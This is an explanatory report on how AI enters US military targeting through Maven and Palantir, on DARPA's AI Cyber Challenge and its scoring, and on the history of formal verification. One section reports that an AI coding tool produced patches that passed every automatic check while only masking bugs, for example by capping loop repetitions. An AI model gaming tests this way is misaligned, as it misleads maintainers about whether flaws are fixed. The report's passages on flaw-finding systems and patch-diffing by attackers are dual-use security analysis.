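Maven Smart System is the map-based program that US forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Washington think tank CSIS explains how the system's parts fit together in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

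Suppose a drone films a row of trucks beside a warehouse. The video joins a stream of satellite images, radar readings, intercepted signals and documents (US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024). A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, finds the trucks and draws a yellow box around each one on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the labels and can then ask in ordinary English whether similar trucks have stopped there before. A separate language model searches thousands of earlier detections for a pattern. If an officer is considering a strike, Palantir's software lists the aircraft nearby and compares their distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The officer decides, gives the order in the same program and watches the result.

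| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | Collects images, signals and reports | Armed forces, intelligence agencies and commercial sellers | The Pentagon |
| Computer vision | Labels objects in images | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and its contractors | Mainly NGA |
| Palantir's software | Puts the data on one map and connects the other layers | Palantir | CDAO, which bought the licences |
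| Language model | Answers questions and summarises | A frontier developer, through Palantir | Probably the Pentagon, through Palantir |
| Operator | Checks labels and approves strikes | Armed forces | The Pentagon |

A frontier developer supplies only one of these layers. A language model learns from web pages, books and code, but the computer-vision models are much more specialised because engineers often train them on images from the field where they will be used.

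Maven was effective before it had a frontier language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks, and Palantir and Anthropic did not announce plans to bring it there until November 2024. Most of the gain therefore probably came from computer vision and having all the data in one place.

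Language models may have added a lot since then. An anonymous NGA official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that estimate is right, a general model is very valuable to the military, but CSIS doesn't report how the gain was measured.

The operator may matter less than the diagram of layers suggests. Palantir maintains that people select and approve every target (The News International, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*). But Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the targets separately, but a planner working at that speed can't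 examine much. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders may become too willing to accept what the software recommends.

### What the Pentagon pays Palantir

The main Maven contract began in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon has since raised to $1.275 billion, according to HigherGov. The increase came in May 2025, when officials expected demand from military users to surge, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The work is due to finish in late May 2029. Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* describes a separate, Army-led $99.8 million contract to extend Maven beyond the combatant commands.

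In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using it by then. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related program for managing battles, more than the main contract's five-year ceiling. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026).

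Palantir also has a broader agreement with the Army, signed in 2025 and worth up to $10 billion over a decade. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) explains that the Army wants to use the agreement to consolidate its data and software systems. Both contract values are ceilings, so Palantir's revenue is a better guide to how much the government actually buys.

Palantir earned nearly $1.9 billion from the US government in 2025. Fortune (2025) put the first three quarters at almost $1.3 billion, and Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* (2026) gives $570 million for the fourth. Palantir (2026) reported $953 million for the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. By comparison, the Pentagon had committed $2.0 million to OpenAI by the end of March, an amount Palantir earns in less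 than five hours at its third-quarter rate.

The US government supplied 41% of Palantir's revenue that quarter, while government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's, so Palantir has far more reason to build what the Pentagon asks for. Maven is a clear case of steering because it matches targets with aircraft, which commercial customers such as banks don't need. The Pentagon got a much more capable targeting system without having to persuade a frontier developer to retrain a model.

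Palantir is becoming less dependent on the government, though. Its sales to American companies reached $984 million in the same quarter, passing its US government revenue for the first time. Palantir sells those companies the same software it uses in Maven to connect language models to data, so even some of its integration work isn't specifically military.

### Swapping the model

Palantir had to remove Claude from Maven after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. The removal is a useful test of where the specialised work lies. If Claude had a lot of military skill that was hard to copy, another company's model should have struggled to replace it within months.

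Removing Anthropic from the Pentagon's Maven software looked difficult at first. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites sources who told Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also said that a model on a classified network needs far more integration work than one on a public cloud.

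Accounts differ on how long the change took. On September 10 Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". In early October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described Claude as embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). It is unclear whether Maven itself still ran Claude that week. Even by the slowest account, the whole Pentagon switched in a little more than seven months.

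On October 11 Sankar said the replacement had not affected operations. By then the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, and users who built AI applications could choose among them. Sankar has an interest in saying the switch went well, since he also credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a comparison of Maven's performance before and after the change.

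The replacement still supports the view that integrators do most of the specialised work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that these models are "not just plug and play". The change did take effort, but Palantir and the government spent much of it redoing prompts, workflows and connections to secure networks. None of that work required a developer to train a new model for targeting.

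The test has a weakness, however, because frontier models could be interchangeable if their developers had all adapted them to the same government needs. Anthropic had probably trained its government version of Claude to handle intelligence documents better, and the models that replaced it may have had similar training. The replacement is therefore good evidence that Maven doesn't depend on anything unique to Claude, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon has had no effect on language models. A better test would be to put ordinary commercial versions into Maven and measure how much worse they do.

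### Anduril's drones

OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership in December 2024 to improve defences against drones. They planned to use OpenAI's models to combine time-sensitive data and reduce operators' workload. These defences have to track fast objects continuously, which sensors and small specialised programs do better than a language model. OpenAI's models would be more useful for explaining the situation to the person in charge.

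This arrangement resembles Maven's, except that the companies said they would train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats. If OpenAI did so, a military supplier's data changed the model itself, at least in a version made for the partnership. The announcement does not prove that the companies carried out the plan, and they did not say whether what the models learned could pass into OpenAI's commercial products.

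Anduril's business is much larger than anything the Pentagon has offered OpenAI. In March 2026 the Army combined more than 120 purchases from the company into one agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. That ceiling covers equipment as well as software, so it can't be compared directly with the $200 million ceilings for frontier developers. According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

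A winning entry in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest divides the work similarly. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, leads the team. OpenAI's model would only translate spoken orders, so OpenAI doesn't have to train a model to fly a drone.

### Scale AI's models and tests

Scale AI went further than Palantir or Anduril in modifying a language model. In November 2024 it introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on material such as military doctrine and international humanitarian law. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so Scale could do this without Meta's engineers. But Meta's usage policy had banned military uses, so Meta had to change it to let US defence agencies and contractors use the model.

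Scale's Defense Llama is probably the clearest example of military specialization outside a frontier developer, but specialized training did not bring it to expert level. An advertisement from Scale showed the model answering a question about which bombs to use against a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. When a better general model appears, the integrator also has to repeat the specialized training or keep using the older copy, and users may prefer the newer general model anyway.

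In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge. The project uses AI agents to help staff draft and compare plans for military operations, starting at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Anduril and Microsoft joined as partners, making Thunderforge another case of an integrator combining other companies' software and models into a military product.

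Scale's testing work is more likely to affect frontier models. In February 2024 CDAO hired the company to create a framework for testing language models on military tasks, such as organising the lessons in post-operation reports. Scale had military experts write questions and good answers, and kept some of the material out of training so that developers couldn't train a model just to pass the test.

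Tests like these could influence a developer that never sees the questions, because the scores alone can show which version of its model does better on military work. It is not publicly known whether Scale's tests are among the benchmark datasets that developers can receive under their 2025 agreements. Scale also has a conflict of interest as a tester, because Meta bought a 49% stake in the company for about $14.3 billion in June 2025. The Pentagon has good reason to have someone else check any results that favour Meta's models.

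### What reaches the developers

An integrator can also tell a developer what its customers need. When Maven's users choose one model over another, the losing developer has a reason to find out why. But businesses also want fast and capable models, so this feedback would rarely lead a developer to build something it wouldn't have built anyway.

A developer may give more weight to a request that comes through Palantir than to the same request from the Pentagon, because Palantir now earns more from American companies than from the US government. If Palantir asked for a model that follows links between database records more accurately, the developer could expect the improvement to be useful to hospitals and manufacturers as well as the armed forces. That might make the change worthwhile, but the Pentagon's demand would be only part of the reason for it.

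Much of the data in Maven is classified, so a developer can't simply copy it into the training set for a commercial model. Engineers can carry lessons back more easily, and OpenAI now sends some of its own to work with military staff. An engineer who sees a model confuse two similar place names in a classified report, for example, can improve how the next model handles names without copying the report.

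Integrators may also come to need frontier developers less. The Information notes that Palantir doesn't develop its own large language models, but the company now promotes open-weight models further trained to work with its software. If Maven uses such models, Palantir could adjust what they know and which requests they refuse without asking the original developer. The Pentagon would then not need to bargain with a frontier developer over refusals, as it did with OpenAI, and the original developer might never learn how its model had changed.

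## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA started a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Teams could earn far more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one, which makes the contest a clear recent example of a government trying to buy a defensive skill. DARPA also published the rules and most of the results, so outsiders can examine the contest much more closely than the Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers.

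### The contest

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. Competing teams worked on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on this software, although volunteers maintain much of it. DARPA set the goal and let the teams choose the method, as it had in its desert race for driverless vehicles.

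Forty-two teams entered the challenge. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, their systems found 22 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 15 of them. Seven teams went on to the final. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes over the whole contest, and teams had to agree to release their code.

Frontier developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to the finalists, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Google also helped design the challenges and built its own system to test them (Google, 2024).

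The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the organisers' records, counts 63 planted flaws in C and Java programs. The organisers wrote most of them themselves so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

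### How the rules rewarded patching

Teams could score in four ways under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

| Submission | Maximum points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Found flaw | 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | A fix that stops every known crash from the flaw and passes the program's tests |
| Judgment of a reported flaw | 1 | A correct verdict on whether the report is true |
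| Bundle | 7 | Correct links between a flaw, its patch and a report about it |

The points for the first three fell with time. DARPA multiplied them by

T = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

which is 1 at the start of a challenge and 0.5 at the deadline. It then multiplied the team's total for that challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A wrong bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained.

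In this invented example, a team has 12 hours to examine a program. It finds a flaw after 3 hours, submits a patch that doesn't fix it, and submits a working patch after 6 hours. It then links the flaw to the working patch.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Found flaw | 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Working patch | 6 × 0.75 | 4.50 |
| Bundle | Half of (1.75 + 4.50) | 3.13 |
| Total before accuracy | | 9.38 |

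Three of the four submissions were accurate, so A is 0.996 and the final score is 9.34. A team that found the same flaw at the same time and stopped there would get 1.75 points, so it would need six such flaws to beat the team that patched one.

The actual results followed the same pattern. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws to the winner's 43, but a bug in its system blocked most of its patches. The team finished sixth, with 105 points to the winner's 393.

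DARPA penalized wrong patches lightly. If the team in the example had submitted nine failed patches instead of one, it would still have scored 6.4. But even a light penalty could change the ranking when scores were close. Theori, a security company, submitted 63 patches, and only about a third were correct. The accuracy multiplier dropped it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

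### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA announced the results on August 8, 2025. The systems had also found real flaws that nobody had planted, though counts of these flaws differ.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws, DARPA's count | Real flaws, Zhang and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 of 63 | 18 | 25 |
| Patched | 43 of 63 | 11 | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues published their count months later, so it may include flaws that the organisers had not confirmed by August. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs and none in C.

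In the final, the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. Some of the improvement came from better commercial models. Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, and all three came out in spring 2025. DARPA had also changed the rules. At the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could score for patching it, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

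The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct or not, after removing duplicates. DARPA may have included duplicates, since one team submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw.

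The cost per correct patch is a better measure. The seven teams spent an average of $3,600 for each of the about 99 correct patches they produced. That figure includes the cost of finding the flaws, but not the two years of work on the systems.

### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, which won the $4 million first prize, brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes how the team's system combined language models with two older methods, fuzzing and program analysis.

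Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on random inputs until something breaks. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and changes it further at random. Extra checks built into the program stop it as soon as it misuses memory, for example by reading past the end of a list. But randomly changed inputs rarely match a strict format. If a program reads only compressed files, almost every random input fails at the first step, and the code after that step goes untested.

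A language model can read the code and work out what input format the program expects. Team Atlanta's models wrote short scripts that produced suitable inputs, which the fuzzers then varied. One of the team's program analysis tools followed a single run and calculated how the input would have to change for the program to take a different branch. Another mapped which functions call which, so that the fuzzers could aim at risky code.

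When an input caused a crash, the system ran it again to confirm the fault and checked whether the fault was new. It then passed the crash report to eight patching agents built on language models. An agent searched the code for the cause and wrote a fix. The system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and ran the program's own tests. If the fix failed, the agent used the error to try again.

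Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without language models, on every planted flaw to see how much the models added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, many of which could be triggered only by inputs that met strict format rules or other conditions that a random input would almost never meet.

Fuzzing was not essential to a good result, however. Theori came third by relying mostly on language models, and spent less than a third as much as Team Atlanta. Its team leader told Infosecurity Magazine that the system would still work without its non-AI part.

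Reliability probably affected the ranking more than either method did. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space and may have crashed the second- and third-placed teams' systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have reached the top three if it had kept running. Several of them belonged to Team Atlanta, the winner, so they had no obvious reason to play down its more advanced techniques.

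### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Patches are harder to check than reported flaws. An input that crashes the program confirms a flaw, but a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them to two general patching tools, one of which was Anthropic's Claude Code. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check.

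Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. If a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, the tool might only limit the number of repetitions. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The patch passed because the program's tests didn't check the colours.

The two highest-placed teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Systems with accurate patches tended to test each fix against many crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program or have a language model review the fix.

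DARPA discouraged such shortcuts by testing each patch against the crashing inputs from every team, not just its own team's, and by having people review the patches after the round. In this respect it was a much better buyer than in the 1970s, when a speech system could meet the agency's target without being useful. But maintainers who receive patches from these systems have to do their own review.

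### After the contest

Four teams released their code on the day of the announcement, and the others followed. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Adoption was slow at first because the teams had designed their systems for the contest. The systems ran on large clusters of rented computers, spent hundreds of dollars on each challenge, and relied on DARPA's own interfaces. A volunteer who maintains a small program needs an inexpensive tool that runs on one machine.

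Some of the researchers therefore built OSS-CRS, a common framework for combining parts of different teams' systems. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took on the project in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, which grew out of the fourth-placed team's system, and has accepted a third tool.

The tools are finding flaws in real software. *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), an OpenSSF podcast, discussed bugs that the teams' systems had found in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, credits FuzzingBrain with finding 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest. It doesn't give the number that maintainers have fixed, which would better measure whether the contest made software safer.

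### Did the contest change the models?

One of DARPA's stated objectives for the final was to encourage the adaptation of "foundational AI models toward security-centric use cases". But the prizes went to the teams, which had little reason to train models. The rules allowed custom models only if a team published the weights and showed the organisers how to reproduce the training. Training a model was also a lot of work with an uncertain payoff, and teams could use good commercial models with free credits.

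Two teams trained open models further, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, according to Zhang and colleagues. It used a small version of Meta's Llama to pick out the code that a patching agent needed to read. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the systems by the runner-up, Trail of Bits, also names Team Atlanta as the only team known to have used such a model.

The developers had even less reason to change their models for the contest. They received no prize money and gave away credits worth more than $1 million. The seven teams together used $82,000 worth of language models in the scored round, about as much as Anthropic earned every ten minutes in 2025. The extra revenue (R) was zero or less, so only spillovers (S), such as publicity or lessons for other products, could have justified any work.

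One developer, Anthropic, did make a small change. It normally limits how much text a customer can send its models each minute, and Kim and colleagues report that the organisers persuaded it to raise the teams' limits more than fourfold. This let the teams use Claude more heavily without changing what Claude could do.

The contest's data could have a larger effect. DARPA required teams to record their prompts to language models and the responses, and it planned to publish such records along with the challenges. A developer could train or test a model on the planted flaws, the inputs that cause crashes, and the known fixes, though there is no public evidence that any developer has done so. This would resemble the Chinese companies' use of police video, except that every competitor could get the same data.

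Developers' own work also suggests that they would have improved these skills without DARPA. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software has found more than 10,000 flaws since it began in 2016, seven years before the contest. Claude Code, which Anthropic built for ordinary programmers, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws in Zhang and colleagues' test, although the test was easier than the contest because the tool didn't have to find the flaws first.

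AI systems kept improving at cybersecurity after the prizes ended. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2026 results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as striking in both finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber, the highest risk level in its safety framework. DARPA's contest gave no points for breaking into systems, so it can't easily explain a model whose ability to do so makes it dangerous. A more likely cause is better general programming skill, which businesses pay for.

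The challenge may still have had some influence, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all worked with the organisers and could have learned from them. But the improvement in repairing flaws looks like a change that developers would have made anyway (the third row of the table in the opening section).

The case that DARPA steered development is much stronger for the tools around the models than for the models themselves. Seven teams built systems that handled every step from searching code to submitting a patch, and they released them for free. A security company might have built something similar, but it would have had good reason to keep the code secret. The scoring also changed how the teams worked. For instance, Trail of Bits and Shellphish wrote software to find the smallest set of patches that covered all their crashes, because redundant patches lowered their accuracy.

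How long this influence lasts depends on how capable models become. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, which would make some of the teams' work unnecessary. They also expect fuzzing and other conventional checks to remain useful, because language models still hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question.

### Can patching improve without helping attackers?

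An input that crashes a program gives attackers a starting point, but they must still turn it into a working attack. DARPA gave points for that step in its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–16, which focused on exploiting flaws, but not in the AI Cyber Challenge. Leaving it out probably limited how much the contest helped attackers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the released systems to generate attacks.

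A buyer can't avoid this problem by paying only for patches, because a system has to be good at finding flaws to be good at patching them. Most of the teams patched only flaws they had already triggered. Three teams also tried to patch suspected flaws without a crashing input, and by DARPA's count this produced 3 of the 11 patches for real flaws. This approach avoids creating an input that an attacker could start from, but it is riskier because the system has no crash to test the patch against.

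Skill at reading code changes also helps both defenders and attackers. Of the 22 planted flaws that the teams found and ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in challenges that gave the systems a recent change to the program. A maintainer can use this skill to check new code before releasing it. An attacker could use it to read a security patch, work out which flaw the patch repairs, and attack machines that haven't installed it.

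Other parts of the job, such as checking patches and sorting bug reports, help defenders almost exclusively. An attacker doesn't care whether a patched program still draws the right colours or whether a maintainer receives the same report five times. Funding this work would therefore do little for attackers, and wrong patches are common enough that it is badly needed. Another option is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, which avoids patching them one at a time.

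For now, the systems are better at finding flaws than at patching them. By Zhang and colleagues' count, they left 13 of the 25 real flaws for people to fix. The organisers reported the flaws privately and gave maintainers up to 90 days to fix them before publishing details. An attacker who finds a flaw with the same free tools won't wait for a fix, so a government that wants defenders to benefit most may also have to pay maintainers to review and release repairs faster.

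## Military funding of formal verification

In formal verification, engineers write exactly what a program should do in mathematical language, then prove that it always does it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step. This is an alternative to patching flaws one at a time. US security agencies have paid for this work since the 1970s, so its history is a good test of whether a government can get safer software by asking for it.

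### What a proof covers

Suppose a program takes a whole number x and outputs −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The specification is that the output is never negative. If x is negative, −x is positive. If x isn't negative, the output is x, which meets the specification. There are no other cases, so the program meets the specification for every number, including those nobody would have thought to test.

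The proof can still be misleading. A program that always outputs 0 meets the same specification, which should also have required the output to be x or −x. The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic, but many programs can only store whole numbers between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The positive version of the lowest number doesn't fit in that range, so the computer may output the negative number again. A careful engineer would include this limit in the proof, but no mathematical model covers everything about real hardware, and a proof about software can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

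These gaps matter in practice. CompCert is a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a proof of correctness. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware. Regehr used about six years of processor time to look for cases where the verified part produced wrong code, and found none.

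### Paying for secure systems

The armed forces became interested in the 1960s, when several people began using one computer at the same time. A user with a low clearance might be able to read someone else's secret files, and expert teams that tried to break into these systems always succeeded. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that working around the problem cost the service $100 million a year. It proposed an $8 million research program, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). The panel wanted a "security kernel", a small core program that checks every request for data. If the kernel works, flaws in most of the other software can't expose secrets, so engineers have much less to verify.

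Government agencies funded several attempts at formal verification, and most fell short. SRI began designing a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973, but its 1980 report suggested that "provably" might be replaced with "potentially". Researchers at UCLA verified 35 to 40% of their kernel. A military network called Autodin II led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant, and the Pentagon cancelled the network in 1982.

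The Pentagon then tried to get computer companies to build secure systems as part of their normal business. In August 1983 it published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of their products. Only the top grade, A1, required formal verification, and it required a proof only of the design, not that the code followed it. Officials had expected to add a higher grade for verified code, but a specialist using the tools of the time could verify only about two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

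Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading program for finding proofs, called the Pentagon's standard "nonsense" because verifying a design proves nothing about the code that runs. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that verifying code is pointless if the design is wrong, and that a company would have released several new versions by the time anyone finished a full proof. Both objections were sound, and together they explain why the proofs were expensive but gave buyers limited assurance.

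### A kernel that never went on sale

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer maker, began planning an A1 product for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel divided one machine into several isolated virtual machines. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that the kernel kept the standard interfaces of DEC's operating systems so customers could still run their existing applications. The developers worked on a machine in a locked room inside a locked laboratory.

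Customers began testing the kernel in late 1989, and the tests went well. DEC cancelled it in 1990 without selling a copy. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that too few customers would buy it, though some of his colleagues disagreed. The VAX hardware it ran on was slow by then, the kernel didn't support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. The government had asked for the product, but its export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to NATO allies.

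Honeywell's experience supports Lipner's judgment. Its SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 grade, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that aiming for A1 instead of the next grade down would expand the market by 5% at best.

Agencies asked for high security but then bought less secure products. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that officials issued requests that implied strong security requirements, then waived or weakened those requirements. Evaluations could take years, which made secure products expensive and out of date. Officials bought cheaper, newer products instead, and low sales kept the price of secure products high.

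The number of evaluations at each grade shows how little market demand there was for A1. The counts come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Some products were evaluated more than once.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can open their files | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels classified data and enforces rules on it | 28 |
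| B2 and B3 | The same, with a more rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the design is secure | 4 |

In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors got their operating systems evaluated at C2. A purchasing rule was therefore much more effective than a published grade, though C2 required far less than A1. Lipner thinks it is an open question whether companies would have added the same features anyway.

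### HACMS and the attack teams

DARPA returned to formal verification in 2012 with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Its managers say that the existing software CompCert, from the French research institute INRIA, and seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research group NICTA, gave them confidence that the program could succeed. The Pentagon was paying people to apply an invention that already worked, as it had with the integrated circuit.

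seL4 keeps programs apart, so that one can't read or change another's data without permission. It has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing it took two person-years and proving it correct took eleven, with another nine spent on the tools. At 220 working days a year, eleven person-years comes to about four verified lines a day, which is no faster than in the 1980s. But a kernel is unusually hard to verify because its parts depend so heavily on one another.

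The HACMS teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired professional hackers to attack both aircraft and gave them the source code and design documents.

| Target | Attackers' advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Six weeks to prepare | They took control of it in flight |
| Original Little Bird | Six weeks to prepare | They could have crashed or diverted it |
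| Rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks to prepare | They couldn't break in remotely |
| Both aircraft with seL4 | Full control of one section of the software | They couldn't get out of that section |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | They compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew safely |

The engineers didn't have to verify everything on board. On Little Bird, they first ran the old software on top of seL4, then divided it into compartments and rewrote the most important ones. They left the camera software unverified and expected it to have flaws, but seL4 prevented an attacker who took over that software from reaching the flight controls. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers.

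Six weeks of failed attacks don't establish that a system is secure, and DARPA had ruled out some methods, such as radio jamming. The developers acknowledge that they had no proof covering the whole aircraft and that seL4's proofs don't cover timing channels, which leak a program's secrets through how long its operations take. In 2019 *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* listed the code that starts the kernel as still to be verified. Even so, the attackers had far more information and access than most real attackers would, and the results before and after the rebuild were very different.

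### Who adopted the results

DARPA's managers hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that companies would then learn to produce them and could use the same skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Fisher recounts in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress responded to HACMS only by telling the Pentagon to study its methods. That directive did not itself create any sales for companies that could produce proofs.

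seL4 has found some buyers. The Australian company Penten built it into a secure communication device that several defence forces use, and the German company HENSOLDT Cyber has been developing products based on it, according to UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems*. These are small markets compared with ordinary operating systems. DARPA still cites HACMS as proof of concept in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, nearly a decade after the Little Bird flight.

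Military funding did more for verification research than for products. Few businesses would have paid SRI or UCLA to attempt these proofs in the 1970s, and the funding helped develop tools and train specialists when the field had little to sell. But government support wasn't always steady or helpful. The Air Force cut off its computer security program in 1976. Stephen Walker, who later led the Pentagon's efforts, complained that the government was killing promising verification tools by restricting who could use them and making researchers convert them to run on an outdated system.

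Formal verification also benefited from progress that the military didn't control. Computers became much faster, and so did the programs that search for proofs. The best program from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems from a standard set, while the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same machine.

Businesses have adopted the cheapest forms of verification without a government order. Facebook built INFER, which checks a change to its code in under ten minutes. It proves only that certain common errors are absent, but that is useful to a company that releases software constantly. A government that wants stronger proofs has to pay for the extra work, because customers satisfied with INFER won't pay for it.

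### Proofs written by AI

Writing the proof took eleven of the thirteen person-years spent on seL4, excluding work on the tools. AI that wrote proofs without help could therefore cut the cost of a similar kernel by up to 85%, although people would still have to decide what the specification should require. A verified product might then make a profit with far fewer buyers than DEC needed.

DARPA is trying to lower the cost of formal verification. Its PROVERS program aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods. TRACTOR aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. A third program, expMath, aims to develop AI that can help mathematicians with new proofs. All three fund research, so they don't give companies a customer for verified software.

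The UK's civilian Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a related program, *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical safety guarantees, with a verified "gatekeeper" limiting what the AI could do. ARIA set aside £18 million of that to train AI models for this work.

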